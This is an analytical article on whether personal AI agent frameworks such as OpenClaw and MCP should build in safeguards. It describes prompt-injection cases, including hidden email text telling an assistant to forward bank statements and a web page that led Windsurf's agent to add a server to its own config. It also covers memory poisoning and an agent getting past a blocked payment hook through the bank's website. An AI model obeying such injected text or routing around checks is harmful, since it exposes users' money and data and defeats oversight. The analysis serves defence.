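# Built-in safeguards or application-level responsibility in AI agent frameworks for personal tasks

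## What a personal agent framework does and where a safeguard can be placed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses other software to carry out tasks for a person. The model itself only produces text. An agent framework, also called a harness, runs the model in a loop, passes it context and memory, and carries out the operations the model requests in that text. OpenClaw, Microsoft Agent Framework and LangChain are well-known frameworks. OpenClaw is a nearly finished assistant that an individual can install, while LangChain is closer to a set of components for programmers.

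Personal agents read a person's mail, remember their preferences, spend their money and operate devices in their home, so a mistake or an attack can expose letters, empty an account or open a door. People who build and study these systems disagree about who should supply the protections. They could come from the framework's developers, from the application developer, or from an outside party such as the bank that executes a payment. The application developer turns a framework into a working assistant by choosing its model, tools, permissions and settings. The operator, who installs and configures a running agent, also has a part. When people host an assistant on their own computers, the operator is usually the user.

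### One request through the loop

The example used throughout is an invented household assistant. It runs on a small computer in the user's home, and the user writes to it through a messaging app. It can read and send the user's email, keep notes on their preferences, pay bills from their bank account and unlock the front door. One morning the user writes, "Pay the plumber's invoice, and let him in at three."

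The framework first assembles the context, which is everything the model receives as input. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK (a toolkit for putting such a loop into other applications), the context includes the user's prompt, a system prompt with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The household assistant's framework adds notes from persistent memory, which it saved in earlier sessions, such as a note that the user usually pays tradespeople from the joint account.

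The framework then sends this bundle to the model, which often runs in someone else's data centre. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, observe that personal assistants such as OpenClaw route nearly every query to cloud models, often with sensitive data in it. A practical reason is accuracy, which fell by 25 to 39 percentage points on personal tasks when they replaced the cloud model Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough for consumer hardware, and left the rest of the framework unchanged. They came within 3.2 points of the best cloud system, on average, only after retuning the whole system around the local model. So the statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* that all processing happens on the user's machine is true only for people who also run the model there.

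The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Here it requests a search of the mailbox for the plumber's invoice. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so the framework checks the arguments against the format the tool expects, runs the search, adds the text of the plumber's email to the context and calls the model again. The model now has the amount and account number, and it returns a tool call for the payment, then another to set a timer for three o'clock. When the model replies without a tool call, the loop ends and the user reads that the plumber has been paid.

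A more complex job can chain dozens of tool calls, and the loop in Anthropic's SDK continues until the model finishes unless the developer sets a limit. OpenClaw allows each attempt by a model 48 hours by default, according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*. The loop can also start without a message from the user. TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* describes how OpenClaw runs on a schedule and can check an inbox every morning, when its owner may be asleep.

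Last, the framework saves a transcript and may write a note to persistent memory, such as the plumber's name and bank details. OpenClaw keeps these notes as plain text files on disk, which the user can open and edit.

A user might try to restrain the assistant by telling it never to pay anyone new without asking. But when the conversation grows longer than the model can take in, Anthropic's SDK replaces the older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Anthropic advises keeping lasting rules in a file that the SDK inserts again with every request, though the model may still not follow them.

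A hook is sturdier. It is a piece of the developer's code that runs before a tool call and can block it. If it does, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The different approach can get around the hook. For example, an assistant that also controls a browser logged in to the bank's website might make the blocked payment by clicking through the site.

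### Where a safeguard can sit

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry group of AI developers, divides an agent into the model, the system controls around it, the harness and the tools. It assigns different parts to developers, deployers, tool providers and users. A slightly finer division is useful for a personal assistant.

| Place | Who controls it | What it could do in the household assistant |
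|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that trains it | Make the model less likely to obey an order inside the plumber's email |
| Framework | The framework's authors | Pause before every payment |
| Application code | The application developer | Offer a payment tool that accepts only payees on a list |
| Operating system or sandbox | The operator | Block every network address except the mail server, the model, the bank and the lock |
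| Service being called | The bank or the lock's maker | Hold a payment until the user confirms it in the bank's own app |
| User | The user | Refuse a request, or never connect the lock |

Safeguards fail in different ways depending on where they are placed. The Frontier Model Forum describes failures from the model and the harness as probabilistic and hard to predict, but treats limits on what the agent's programs and tools can reach as conventional computer security. A blocked network address stays blocked no matter how persuasive the text in the context is. The harness doesn't fit neatly on the probabilistic side, because a hook is also ordinary code, and the Forum calls the harness a natural point of control because every action passes through it.

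A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, addresses and devices the agent's code can reach, keeps damage small but does not distinguish good payments from bad ones. The household assistant needs access to the bank and the lock to be useful, and a sandbox that lets it pay the plumber also lets it pay a thief. The consultancy Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* describes sandboxing an agent as drawing a line between what it may access and what its owner is happy to lose.

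A safeguard in the service an agent calls still applies if an attacker takes over both the model and the framework. For example, Meow, a financial service, lets AI assistants draft payments through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. Meow's server holds each draft, whichever assistant made it, until a person approves it on Meow's own dashboard. This step doesn't protect the user's other services, such as mail, and the person reviewing a payment may not know that the account number came from a forged invoice.

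### Four safeguards

Most of the argument about personal agents concerns four kinds of protection. Defence against prompt injection prevents text that the agent reads from steering it, or limits the damage when it does. User consent is the user's permission for what the agent does with their data, money and accounts. The user may give it in advance, through a permission policy, or case by case, through approval prompts that ask for a yes or no before a single action. Control of memory is the ability to see, correct, limit and delete what the agent carries from one session to the next, and to keep false entries out. Escalation means stopping before a high-stakes action (one that is costly, hard to reverse, or affects the physical world or other people) and handing the decision to a person.

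Consent and escalation may both end in the same approval prompt, but a user's advance consent doesn't remove the need for escalation. Even if the household assistant's user has approved all bill payments, an invoice for ten times the usual amount should stop the loop.

### Indirect prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Suppose an attacker sent the plumber's email. Below the invoice, in white text on a white background, are instructions for the assistant to forward the user's recent bank statements to an outside address and then delete the message. The user sees only the invoice, but the model receives all the text and may return tool calls that carry out the instructions. This is called indirect prompt injection, where the model treats instructions hidden in content the agent reads as if they came from the user.

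The software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models are vulnerable for the same reason they are useful, which is that they follow instructions written in ordinary language. The system prompt, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as a single sequence of text, and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by source. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted commands with untrusted input.

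Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for when this weakness lets an attacker steal data. An agent is exposed if it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. The household assistant meets all three conditions because it has access to the mailbox, the payment history and its own notes, reads messages from anyone who knows the user's address, and can send email. Thoughtworks notes that read and write access to an inbox satisfies the trifecta without any other tool, so the assistant would be exposed even without the payment function and the lock. Willison also counts ways of sending data out that are easy to overlook, such as loading an image from the web or showing the user a link to click, because the address of either can carry stolen information.

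One remedy is to remove one of the three. The Frontier Model Forum suggests processing mail only from trusted senders, limiting which part of the inbox the agent can read, or restricting outgoing mail to approved recipients, and concedes that each makes the agent less useful. An assistant that reads mail only from known senders would miss the invoice from a plumber the user hired yesterday. Developers also train models to resist injected instructions and build software to detect them, but Willison wrote in 2025 that nobody knew how to prevent the attack with complete reliability. His account also bears on who should be responsible, because vendors had promptly fixed almost all the cases he had collected in their own products, usually by closing the route by which data left, but they cannot do this for a user who combines tools from different sources.

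The trifecta tests for data theft, so it misses other harm a personal agent can do. A stranger's email could get the agent to unlock the door at two in the morning without using private data or sending a message. Another email might change the plumber's bank details in the agent's notes. This is memory poisoning, and its effects can come much later. The Forum warns that an agent may keep acting on a false premise long after the original source is gone.

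Some harm happens without an attacker. *Your assistant, your machine, your risk* (Padmanabhan, 2026) retells a case from OpenClaw's documentation in which a user casually asked the assistant to list the files in a home directory, and the assistant posted the entire listing to a group chat.

### Three degrees of "built in"

Many disputes over whether a safeguard is "built in" are about degree. A safeguard can be available for the developer to switch on, on by default but possible for the developer to switch off, or mandatory, meaning that nobody building on the framework can remove it.

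OpenClaw's sandbox belongs to the first group because the operator has to turn it on. It can be left off, used for every session except the main one, or used for all sessions. OpenClaw therefore has a sandbox but runs without it by default. People also turn down safeguards that start switched on. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, offers manual approval, a mode in which an automatic check reviews each action, and a mode called "Skip all approvals". The side panel keeps the user's choice for future sessions, so a choice made impatiently during one task carries over to later ones.

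Claude Duet, the personal agent that Anthropic introduced in autumn 2026, has mandatory safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*, it shows users what it is about to do before it sends a message or makes a payment, and it may not trade stocks or move money between accounts even if the user approves. Anthropic can enforce this because Duet runs on Anthropic's machines. Mandatory safeguards are weaker in open-source software like OpenClaw, since an operator can edit the code to remove them. A limit that must hold against the operator has to be placed somewhere the operator does not control, as Meow's is.

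### Why personal use is different

OpenClaw is the clearest case of a powerful agent reaching private individuals. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 and renamed it several times before settling on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. By then, Padmanabhan reported, it had gained more than 100,000 stars, a mark of user approval on the code-sharing site GitHub, within days. It runs on the user's own computer, connects to a model the user chooses, and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. In March, Krebs on Security (2026) described its rapid adoption, while such agents were spreading among developers and IT workers. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a Spanish user's look back after a year, describes it controlling everything from conversation to a home's entire automation, and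 lists Google, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that followed with their own personal agents.

In a company, someone other than the user normally checks such a system. Walt Powell, a security officer at the IT firm CDW quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, notes that agents built with LangChain usually sit inside formal applications that go through code review and follow the company's infrastructure rules. OpenClaw needs no surrounding application, so it skips those checks, and only the controls on the computer it runs on apply. On a home computer, those are whatever the owner has set up. OpenClaw's design assumes a single trusted operator, and by default it runs commands on that person's machine without asking for approval, which its *Security trust model* describes as intentional.

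Owners did not always set up OpenClaw securely. TechRadar reports that researchers in early 2026 found nearly a thousand installations open to the public with no authentication, and Xataka gives a peak of 42,000 instances exposed on the internet. These figures count risky configurations, not losses, but they are a fair indication of what happens when the person who wants the assistant is solely responsible for securing it. The project has since moved one of these decisions into the software. Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, stops a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without authentication, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026). A hosted product such as Duet goes further, because the vendor takes over much of the operator's work and control.

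The user's consent is also not enough, because a personal agent's data belong partly to other people. A mailbox may hold letters from friends, a doctor's messages and a plumber's bank details, and none of those people agreed to let an assistant read them or send them to a model provider. Other members of the household are affected more directly, since they live in the same home and may use the same assistant. OpenClaw 2.0 lets several people share a session, but its developers state that the sharing controls are not a security boundary. Its incognito mode keeps a conversation out of the normal transcript and the automatic memory on disk. However, the model provider still receives every message, and Help Net Security points out that whoever operates the installation can watch the conversation live. In a family, the operator is likely to be a parent or partner.

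## The case for leaving safeguards to those who build and run the application

The developers of a general framework do not know what others will build with it. The software behind the household assistant could also run a shop's help desk, which has to write to strangers, but in the household a message to an unknown address might carry stolen bank statements. On this view, the framework's developers should provide safeguards, and whoever knows what the application is for should decide which to use and how strictly. Microsoft, OpenClaw's developers and the maintainers of MCP all hold some version of this view, though their products differ considerably.

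### Microsoft's division of the work

In its safety guidance for Agent Framework, Microsoft calls security "a shared responsibility between Agent Framework and application developers", but nearly every task in the guidance falls to the developer. The framework supplies building blocks, and developers validate inputs, secure data flows and configure the tools to suit their scenario.

Microsoft tells developers to distrust the arguments in a tool call as they would text typed into a web form. The household assistant's payment tool, for instance, should check the account number against a list of known payees instead of trying to recognise suspicious ones. The framework runs every tool without asking the user unless the developer requires approval, and Microsoft lists four things to weigh in that decision: whether the tool has side effects, how sensitive its data are, whether the result is reversible,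 and how much a single call can affect. Judging these requires knowing what the tool does, and the framework has only the tool's name, a description and the format of its arguments.

Microsoft's Agent Framework does not restrict the length of inputs and outputs or the rate of requests "because it doesn't know what is reasonable for your scenario". An input limit that suits an assistant for switching on lamps could be too low for one that summarises contracts.

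Microsoft does set a default where one setting suits almost everybody. Its framework treats text without a declared role as a user message, which carries less authority than a system message, and logs sensitive data only if the developer turns that on.

Microsoft kept all this wording between March and June 2026, but added a pointer to FIDES, a form of information-flow control. FIDES labels each piece of content by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and applies fixed rules to those labels before a sensitive tool runs. Microsoft describes it as an experimental feature for Python, and advises developers using the framework's .NET version to require approval for high-risk tools until FIDES is available there. Developers now have a stronger safeguard to build with, but they still decide whether to use it.

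### OpenClaw's trusted operator

Every OpenClaw installation has a gateway, a program that receives messages, passes them to the agent and applies the rules on tools. In their trust model, OpenClaw's developers assume that one gateway serves one operator, or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can message the agent can use whatever tools it has, so people who do not trust each other need separate gateways, ideally under separate accounts or on separate machines.

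A lodger who is allowed to message the household assistant about the shopping can also ask it to unlock the door. Unless the operator changes the defaults or turns on the sandbox, the lodger can also get it to look up what someone else told it in another conversation.

The developers put identity first among their defences, meaning that the operator decides who can talk to the agent. Scope comes next, which covers where the agent may act and with which tools. The model comes last, because the developers assume that an attacker can manipulate it and want to limit the damage when that happens. They write that most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

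That order suits chat better than email. The attacker who sent the plumber's invoice never messages the assistant, which fetches the mail itself, so a check on who may talk to it does not help and protection depends on scope. OpenClaw's developers nonetheless close security reports that show only a successful prompt injection. They accept a report if the injection also gets past an access rule, an authentication check or the sandbox. By this standard, OpenClaw has no vulnerability to fix if the hidden text causes the assistant to forward bank statements with a mail tool that its owner connected.

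The default of running commands without approval, which the developers call "intentional UX" (user experience), follows from the same assumption. They also doubt that approval prompts could serve as a security boundary. An approval covers the exact command and, where possible, one local file, but not everything a program may load once it starts, so an operator who approves a harmless-looking script may be approving more than they see. The developers recommend a sandbox or a separate machine for real isolation. In their longer security guide, they tell operators to "start with the smallest access that still works", which is hard to reconcile with a default that allows every command.

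Writing down the trust model gave OpenClaw's maintainers a standard for separating real violations from the software's normal behaviour. In OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger counts 1,309 security reports on GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026. Maintainers published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. They closed 95 of the 109 reports rated critical. Steinberger mocks the typical bad report as "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer).

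The figures suggest that many critics object to OpenClaw's design and have found no defect in its code. They are poor evidence that the design is safe, because the maintainers judged each report against a model they had written themselves. There were also 535 confirmed problems in 110 days, or nearly five a day. Steinberger's list of repairs includes ways around the sandbox and mistakes in the approval process, and the documentation tells cautious operators to use both of these safeguards.

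Steinberger makes a similar complaint about *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He says the researchers disabled the guardrails, gave the agents broad command-line access and left out the sandbox, then presented the failures as what users get "out of the box". The objection is fair about the guardrails but weaker on the rest, since according to OpenClaw's own documentation the sandbox is off and commands run without approval by default.

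### What a protocol cannot enforce

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sits lower than a framework, and its designers have little control over what an application or a tool does with the messages that pass between them. The Model Context Protocol specification lists principles under which users must explicitly consent to all data access and operations, and the application must obtain consent before it invokes any tool. The specification also acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A message that tells a mail server to send an email looks the same whether or not a person agreed to it.

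Even the requirement to ask for consent is weaker than it sounds. In the specification, words such as "must" have their formal, binding sense only in capitals. The consent principles are in lower case, and the list of things for implementers to do, such as building "robust consent and authorization flows", is introduced with a capitalised SHOULD.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool's developer label it, for example as read-only or destructive, so that an application can ask the user before a risky call. A tool without labels counts as destructive. In March 2026 the protocol's maintainers explained why they treat these labels as hints. A dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. Even with honest labels, a mail-search tool may be harmless in one session and dangerous in another that also has a tool for sending data out. Users routinely combine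 tools from several servers, so no single server's developer knows the whole set. This is probably the best technical evidence for leaving safeguards to those who build and run the application, since the risk depends on a combination that exists only in the finished application. For a guarantee, the maintainers point to network controls and sandboxing.

The July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol moved more of the work to developers. The protocol no longer keeps track of a session, so a server that needs to connect one call to the next has to issue its own identifier, which the model passes back. Maxim Zavodchik, a researcher at the security firm Akamai, told SecurityWeek that critical security boundaries now depend entirely on developers' implementations. He meant this as a warning, and the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) gives a similar one. It describes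 implementations that let an attacker's input reach places where code runs, and concludes that secure defaults have to come from the implementation. Supporters and critics agree that the work falls to developers but disagree about whether developers will do it.

### The end-to-end argument

This kind of reasoning is much older than AI agents. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) asked which functions belong in a computer network and which belong in the programs that use it. Their main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disk may misread the file, the software may miscopy it, the network may lose part of it, and either computer may crash halfway.

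Even if the network guarantees perfect transmission, the program still has to guard against the other faults. It can read the finished copy back from B's disk, calculate a checksum (a short number derived from the file's contents) and compare it with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, it sends the file again. Once the program does this, the network's guarantee affects only how often the program has to retry, not whether the copy is correct. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that a lower layer cannot completely provide a function that needs the application's knowledge. A partial version lower down may still be worthwhile as a way to improve performance, but it adds overhead even for applications that don't need the function.

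Much of this also applies to agents. To judge whether the plumber's payment is right, someone has to know that a plumber came, roughly what the job should cost and which account is the plumber's. The framework can confirm that the account number has the right number of digits, much as a network can confirm that a packet arrived intact. Built-in safeguards can also burden users who don't need them. According to Steinberger, hardening OpenClaw meant giving up features that had worked well on a single home computer, mostly to stop threats from multi-user setups that most owners never face.

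But a file-copying program can try again, while an assistant cannot recall bank statements it has already sent. In the 1984 example, a reliable final check catches whatever the network misses, so a better network improves only speed. Nobody has such a check for an agent's actions. If a framework blocked nine out of ten fraudulent payments, the user would lose money once instead of ten times. The argument for leaving partial functions out of lower layers is therefore much weaker when each failure does lasting harm.

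Saltzer and colleagues make a similar argument about encryption. They want applications to encrypt their own data, since only applications can manage the keys properly and check that a message is authentic. They still see a use for automatic network encryption as "one more firewall" that stops a misbehaving user or program from leaking information. An assistant that has just read an attacker's email counts as such a program. Clark later gave more weight to bad actors. Rickard's *The End-to-End Principle in System Design* describes a follow-up from 2000, which recognised that the internet had filled with people who might not have others' interests at heart.

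Saltzer and colleagues call their principle a guideline and warn designers to identify the "ends" with care. In their example, the network should pass damaged sound along quickly during a telephone call, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat it. Someone playing back a recorded message can't ask, so extra reliability in the lower layers helps. The household assistant faces both situations on the same day. A user who is typing can answer a question about the invoice, but when the assistant checks the inbox at six in the morning, there may be nobody awake to ask.

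The computer scientists Butler Lampson and Robert Sproull made a related proposal for an operating system on a single-user machine. A lower layer may offer any function, as long as an application can replace it with its own version. Applied to agent frameworks, this rules out mandatory safeguards but allows safeguards that are on by default. It supports Microsoft's choice to let developers decide about approval, but not a default of having approval off.

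### Context, false alarms and false assurance

Supporters also argue that a setting that is safe for one user can be useless or harmful for another. A limit of 200 euros per payment would suit a household but would be too low for a landlord who pays builders through the same software. Thoughtworks notes that the limits of a sandbox likewise depend on what the owner is willing to lose.

Another argument is that built-in safeguards raise false alarms. ClawHub, the marketplace for the add-ons ("skills") that extend OpenClaw, has an automated check that flags suspicious skills. In one month, OpenClaw's team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub, and about 460 of them were appeals from authors whose work the check had wrongly flagged. Steinberger doesn't give the total number of flags, so the error rate is unknown. The threat is real, though. TechRadar cites a finding by the security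 firm Bitdefender that around 20 per cent of ClawHub's skills were malicious.

Users who tire of a safeguard's interruptions can turn them off. Willison writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, demands constant attention in its default mode and asks for approval every few steps. With the prompts off, it felt like "a completely different product", able to work through hard problems while its user did something else, though he argues both for and against using it that way. This is one experienced programmer's account, and it concerns prompts in general more than false alarms. It does show why framework developers might hesitate to impose prompts on everyone, because people who turn off a noisy safeguard also lose its useful warnings.

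A safeguard that stays on can also mislead people. Saltzer and colleagues describe a network at MIT that checked data on every hop between machines. Programmers knew about the checks and assumed their files were safe, but the checks did not cover data while it sat inside the relay computers between local networks. One of those computers developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Over time it corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files by hand with old printed listings.

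Mario Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, takes a similar view of agents and dismisses the protections in other programming agents as "mostly security theater". Zechner argues that such protections are largely ineffective once an agent can write and run code, because it can get around a rule against one tool by writing a short program that does the same thing. This matters here because OpenClaw runs on Zechner's small agent, Pi, as the programmer Armin Ronacher explains. Pi leaves isolation to whoever installs it, and its documentation shows how to run the whole agent inside a container, a kind of sandbox.

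The risk of false assurance is a stronger reason to describe a safeguard's limits accurately than to leave the safeguard out. The programmers at MIT went wrong because they thought the checks covered more than they did. Zechner's objection also applies best to agents with a command line. If the household assistant had only four fixed tools and no way to run code, a rule that blocked payments to new accounts would be much harder to get around.

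### The owner's own machine

This position is about freedom as much as engineering, since people run OpenClaw on hardware they own. Steinberger has little patience with reports that "this dangerous opt-in mode is dangerous", or that someone who already holds the access token can do bad things with it. In OpenClaw's longer guide, anyone who can change the installation's settings counts as a trusted operator. The project's developers could hardly do otherwise, since any owner can edit the code. An owner may also have good reasons to take a risk, for instance on a spare computer with nothing valuable on it.

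This covers the owner's own files and money, but not the letters of friends, who never chose the settings.

### When the application developer is a layperson

The main objection is that responsibility for safeguards can fall to people who don't know how to build them. A professional will understand Microsoft's guidance to use parameterised queries and to resolve file paths before checking them. But someone who installs a personal assistant at home becomes application developer, operator and user at once, often without knowing it. TechRadar says OpenClaw is not safe "in its default state" and cites an audit by the security firm Kaspersky that found 512 vulnerabilities, eight of them critical.

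Projects reply, in part, that they never aimed at beginners. Sims, in *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life*, describes an installation process meant for power users and reports Steinberger's admission that the agent is not a polished product and that users should understand the risks. The longer guide in OpenClaw's documentation also tells readers that no setup is "perfectly secure".

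Operators who read that far can also paste in a stricter configuration that keeps the gateway off the network and blocks commands and file access. They can run an audit command that looks for common mistakes and, if they choose, repairs some of them. The repairs are deliberately limited to tightening group chat access, file permissions and the redaction of sensitive details in logs. The assistant can still run commands without asking, because the developers consider that the right setting for one trusted person. More recently, operators have been able to use OpenAI's Codex to run the loop for GPT models, which adds a control that checks each action.

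All of this depends on the owner knowing that there is something to change, and on trouble coming from somebody the owner should not have trusted. In Padmanabhan's home-directory case, however, an ordinary request from the user caused the leak.

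## The case for building safeguards into the framework

An owner who does not know that a setting exists uses the default that the framework's developers chose. Supporters of built-in safeguards conclude that developers should choose safe defaults, since these decide how most installations behave. A beginner is unlikely to tighten a loose default and may discover the problem only after the assistant has sent money to a thief, whereas an expert can loosen a strict one in a minute.

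Shared code also saves effort. Thousands of developers may build on one framework, and without a built-in pause before payments, each of them has to think of adding one, write it correctly and maintain it. A default pause in the framework lets one team do this work for all of them, and its fixes reach every application that installs the update.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) applied this reasoning to software in general in its 2023 secure-by-design guidance. It asked software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to ship products that are safe out of the box. It also suggested replacing hardening guides, which customers follow to make a product safe, with "loosening guides" that explain what customers risk by relaxing a setting. OpenClaw's documentation is a hardening guide in this sense, because it gives operators a stricter configuration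 to paste in.

### A dispute over how MCP starts programs

In 2026 a disagreement about MCP tested these arguments. An assistant can use MCP tool servers on the user's own machine or on others. For a local server, such as one that searches the family's photos for the household assistant, the application's configuration names a program to run. The official software development kits (SDKs), which supply ready-made MCP code in ten programming languages, launch that program. The application and the server then exchange messages through the program's standard input and output, so this is called the stdio transport.

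The SDK runs the program named in the configuration without checking that it is an MCP server. If it isn't, the connection fails and the developer gets an error message, but the program has already run. Anyone who can change the configuration can therefore run software on that machine with the application's access to mail, files and passwords.

Researchers at the security firm OX Security noticed this in GPT Researcher, an open-source tool that let users supply the launch command. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that they first suspected an adapter from LangChain, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code. They contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author also promotes a competing product. Anthropic replied that this was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work"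 and that it considered the design a secure default. In another reply, quoted by ITPro, Anthropic rejected the report because the user has to approve the change to the configuration file.

Other developers gave similar answers. LangChain's developers held application authors responsible for checking input from untrusted sources. The makers of the code editor Cursor pointed out that the user must click to accept the edit. Google called the behaviour a known issue in its Gemini command-line tool and planned no fix in the near term.

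Anthropic amended its security notes to advise developers to use MCP adapters, especially stdio ones, with caution, but it left the code unchanged. OX published its findings in mid-April and accused the industry of shifting the blame. "Developers are not security engineers," its researchers wrote, adding that nobody could expect tens of thousands of them to find and fix the same flaw independently.

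### How many systems were at risk

The headline numbers in OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* are estimates of potential exposure. flyingpenguin lists 73 million downloads of Anthropic's Python SDK, 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP, which add up to roughly the 150 million in the headline. LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the SDK. Someone who installs FastMCP normally downloads the SDK too, so they can be counted twice, and automated build systems download the same packages repeatedly. The figure of 200,000 servers is an upper bound, and OX found 7,374 vulnerable servers open to the internet.

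The results of OX's own attacks are firmer. Its researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms and submitted a malicious test server to eleven MCP marketplaces, nine of which accepted it. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* traces four separate kinds of attack to the same behaviour in the SDKs.

OX's attempts to get each project repaired are good evidence for fixing shared code at the source. The firm made more than 30 separate disclosures. Of the ten catalogued vulnerabilities in its April announcement, three are listed as "patched", one has a warning and six are only "reported". The maintainers of LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building agents, received their report on 11 January and acknowledged it directly on 18 March. More than 900 LangFlow installations were open to the internet, although its developers had designed it for local use.

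### What OX wanted changed

OX proposed four changes, which flyingpenguin lists as follows:

1. Applications launch only servers that a fixed file, the manifest, defines in advance, and no longer accept a raw command.
2. The SDKs keep a list of permitted commands and block high-risk programs by default.
3. Developers must set a "dangerous mode" flag before any part of a launch command can vary while the application runs.
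4. Marketplaces require a security manifest that a developer with a verified identity has signed.

SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* gives a different version, in which the maintainers would retire unsanitised stdio connections and add a command sandbox to the protocol, instead of adding the manifest and the list of permitted commands. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes a smaller request to Anthropic, for either a preset list from which users choose or the flag. Anthropic may therefore have turned down something more modest than the four-part list.

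OX's own research counts against the list of permitted commands. Flowise, another tool for building agents, had such a list and stripped special characters from the input. OX got past both in one step by using a permitted program that can launch other programs. A list inside the SDK would have the same weakness if it permitted the same program, although OX presents the bypass as proof that developers cannot solve the problem application by application. A manifest is stronger because it fixes the whole command, including the arguments.

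*The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a bdtechtalks article, points out that the flag would make a risky choice deliberate and easy to find, since auditors and automated code checks could search for it. The flag would not stop an attack. The article recommends the flag and the manifest to application teams, who can adopt both without waiting for Anthropic. However, OX was worried about teams that don't know to do this, and those teams have more need of a safer SDK.

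### Launching programs is what the transport is for

Hirschberg (2026), the chief technology officer of another security firm, ARMO, defends Anthropic's side in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*. Hirschberg accepts that OX's research is real but disputes the name OX gave to the finding, arguing that if MCP has a critical flaw, so do many ordinary programming tools that read a file and run the command it contains. Jupyter, which data scientists use to run code in notebooks, has started its language engines from such files since about 2015. Git and the package manager npm run commands in a similar way.

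One of these examples, npm, also shows the danger of the design. It lets a package run a command when someone installs it, and in September and November 2025 a worm named Shai-Hulud used this feature to spread through more than 795 packages. Programmers had accepted the feature for years, and it worked as intended.

Hirschberg's more useful point is that a program is working normally when it runs what its configuration names, and the vulnerability appears when an untrusted person's input reaches the configuration. This fits several of OX's cases, including that of Letta AI, a platform for agents with memory. Its interface offered only remote connections, but its servers also accepted local ones. OX's researchers altered a request on its way to Letta AI and ran commands on the company's production machines. Letta AI made the mistake, but a manifest rule in the SDK would have limited the damage.

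The attack on the code editor Windsurf is closer to what a personal assistant faces. Windsurf's agent could edit the file that lists its own MCP servers. Hidden instructions on a website led the agent to add an entry, and the new program ran without further action by the user, who never saw what had changed. Anthropic's defence, that the user approves the change first, fails here. OX considered five AI programming tools vulnerable, including Anthropic's Claude Code, but in all except Windsurf the attack required some interaction from the user, who still had a chance to stop it.

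Hirschberg sees agents that write files as the new part of the problem, because older tools assume that a person reviews a configuration file before the software acts on it. Hirschberg would have all such tools copy direnv, a utility that loads a programmer's settings for each folder. It stores a fingerprint of the file the user approved and asks for approval again after any edit. A household assistant that can install its own add-ons would need a similar check, which naturally belongs in the framework because the framework reads the configuration and starts the program.

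### What has changed since April

MCP's maintainers still treat the launch behaviour as intended. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that the SDKs don't protect the application and a local server from each other, since a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation themselves.

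Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* now requires applications that offer one-click setup of local servers to show the user the exact command in full, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for explicit approval. The consent principles in the specification are not binding, and running the server in a sandbox is only recommended. The approval requirement covers only one-click setup, so it would not have prevented the attack on Letta AI, where the command arrived by another route.

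Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the changes in the July revision, and none of them affects how the SDKs start a local program. The revision does require applications to follow new rules on login credentials, so the maintainers are willing to impose security requirements when they consider the protocol the right place for them.

One change would protect downstream projects only as they install the new version, not all at once as OX claimed. The July revision also introduced a policy that keeps a deprecated feature in the specification for at least twelve months, so retiring unrestricted launch commands there could take a year. Still, a default reaches a growing number of people. By July, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers and their build systems were downloading the SDKs more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate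 at the start of the year.

### The record on the web

Supporters of secure defaults can point to the history of web software. A shop's website might build a database command by inserting the text a customer types into the search box. If an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the database language, the database may run it and let the attacker read or alter the stored data. Parameterised queries prevent this attack, known as SQL injection. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the search term separately, so the database treats the term as a plain value whatever it contains.

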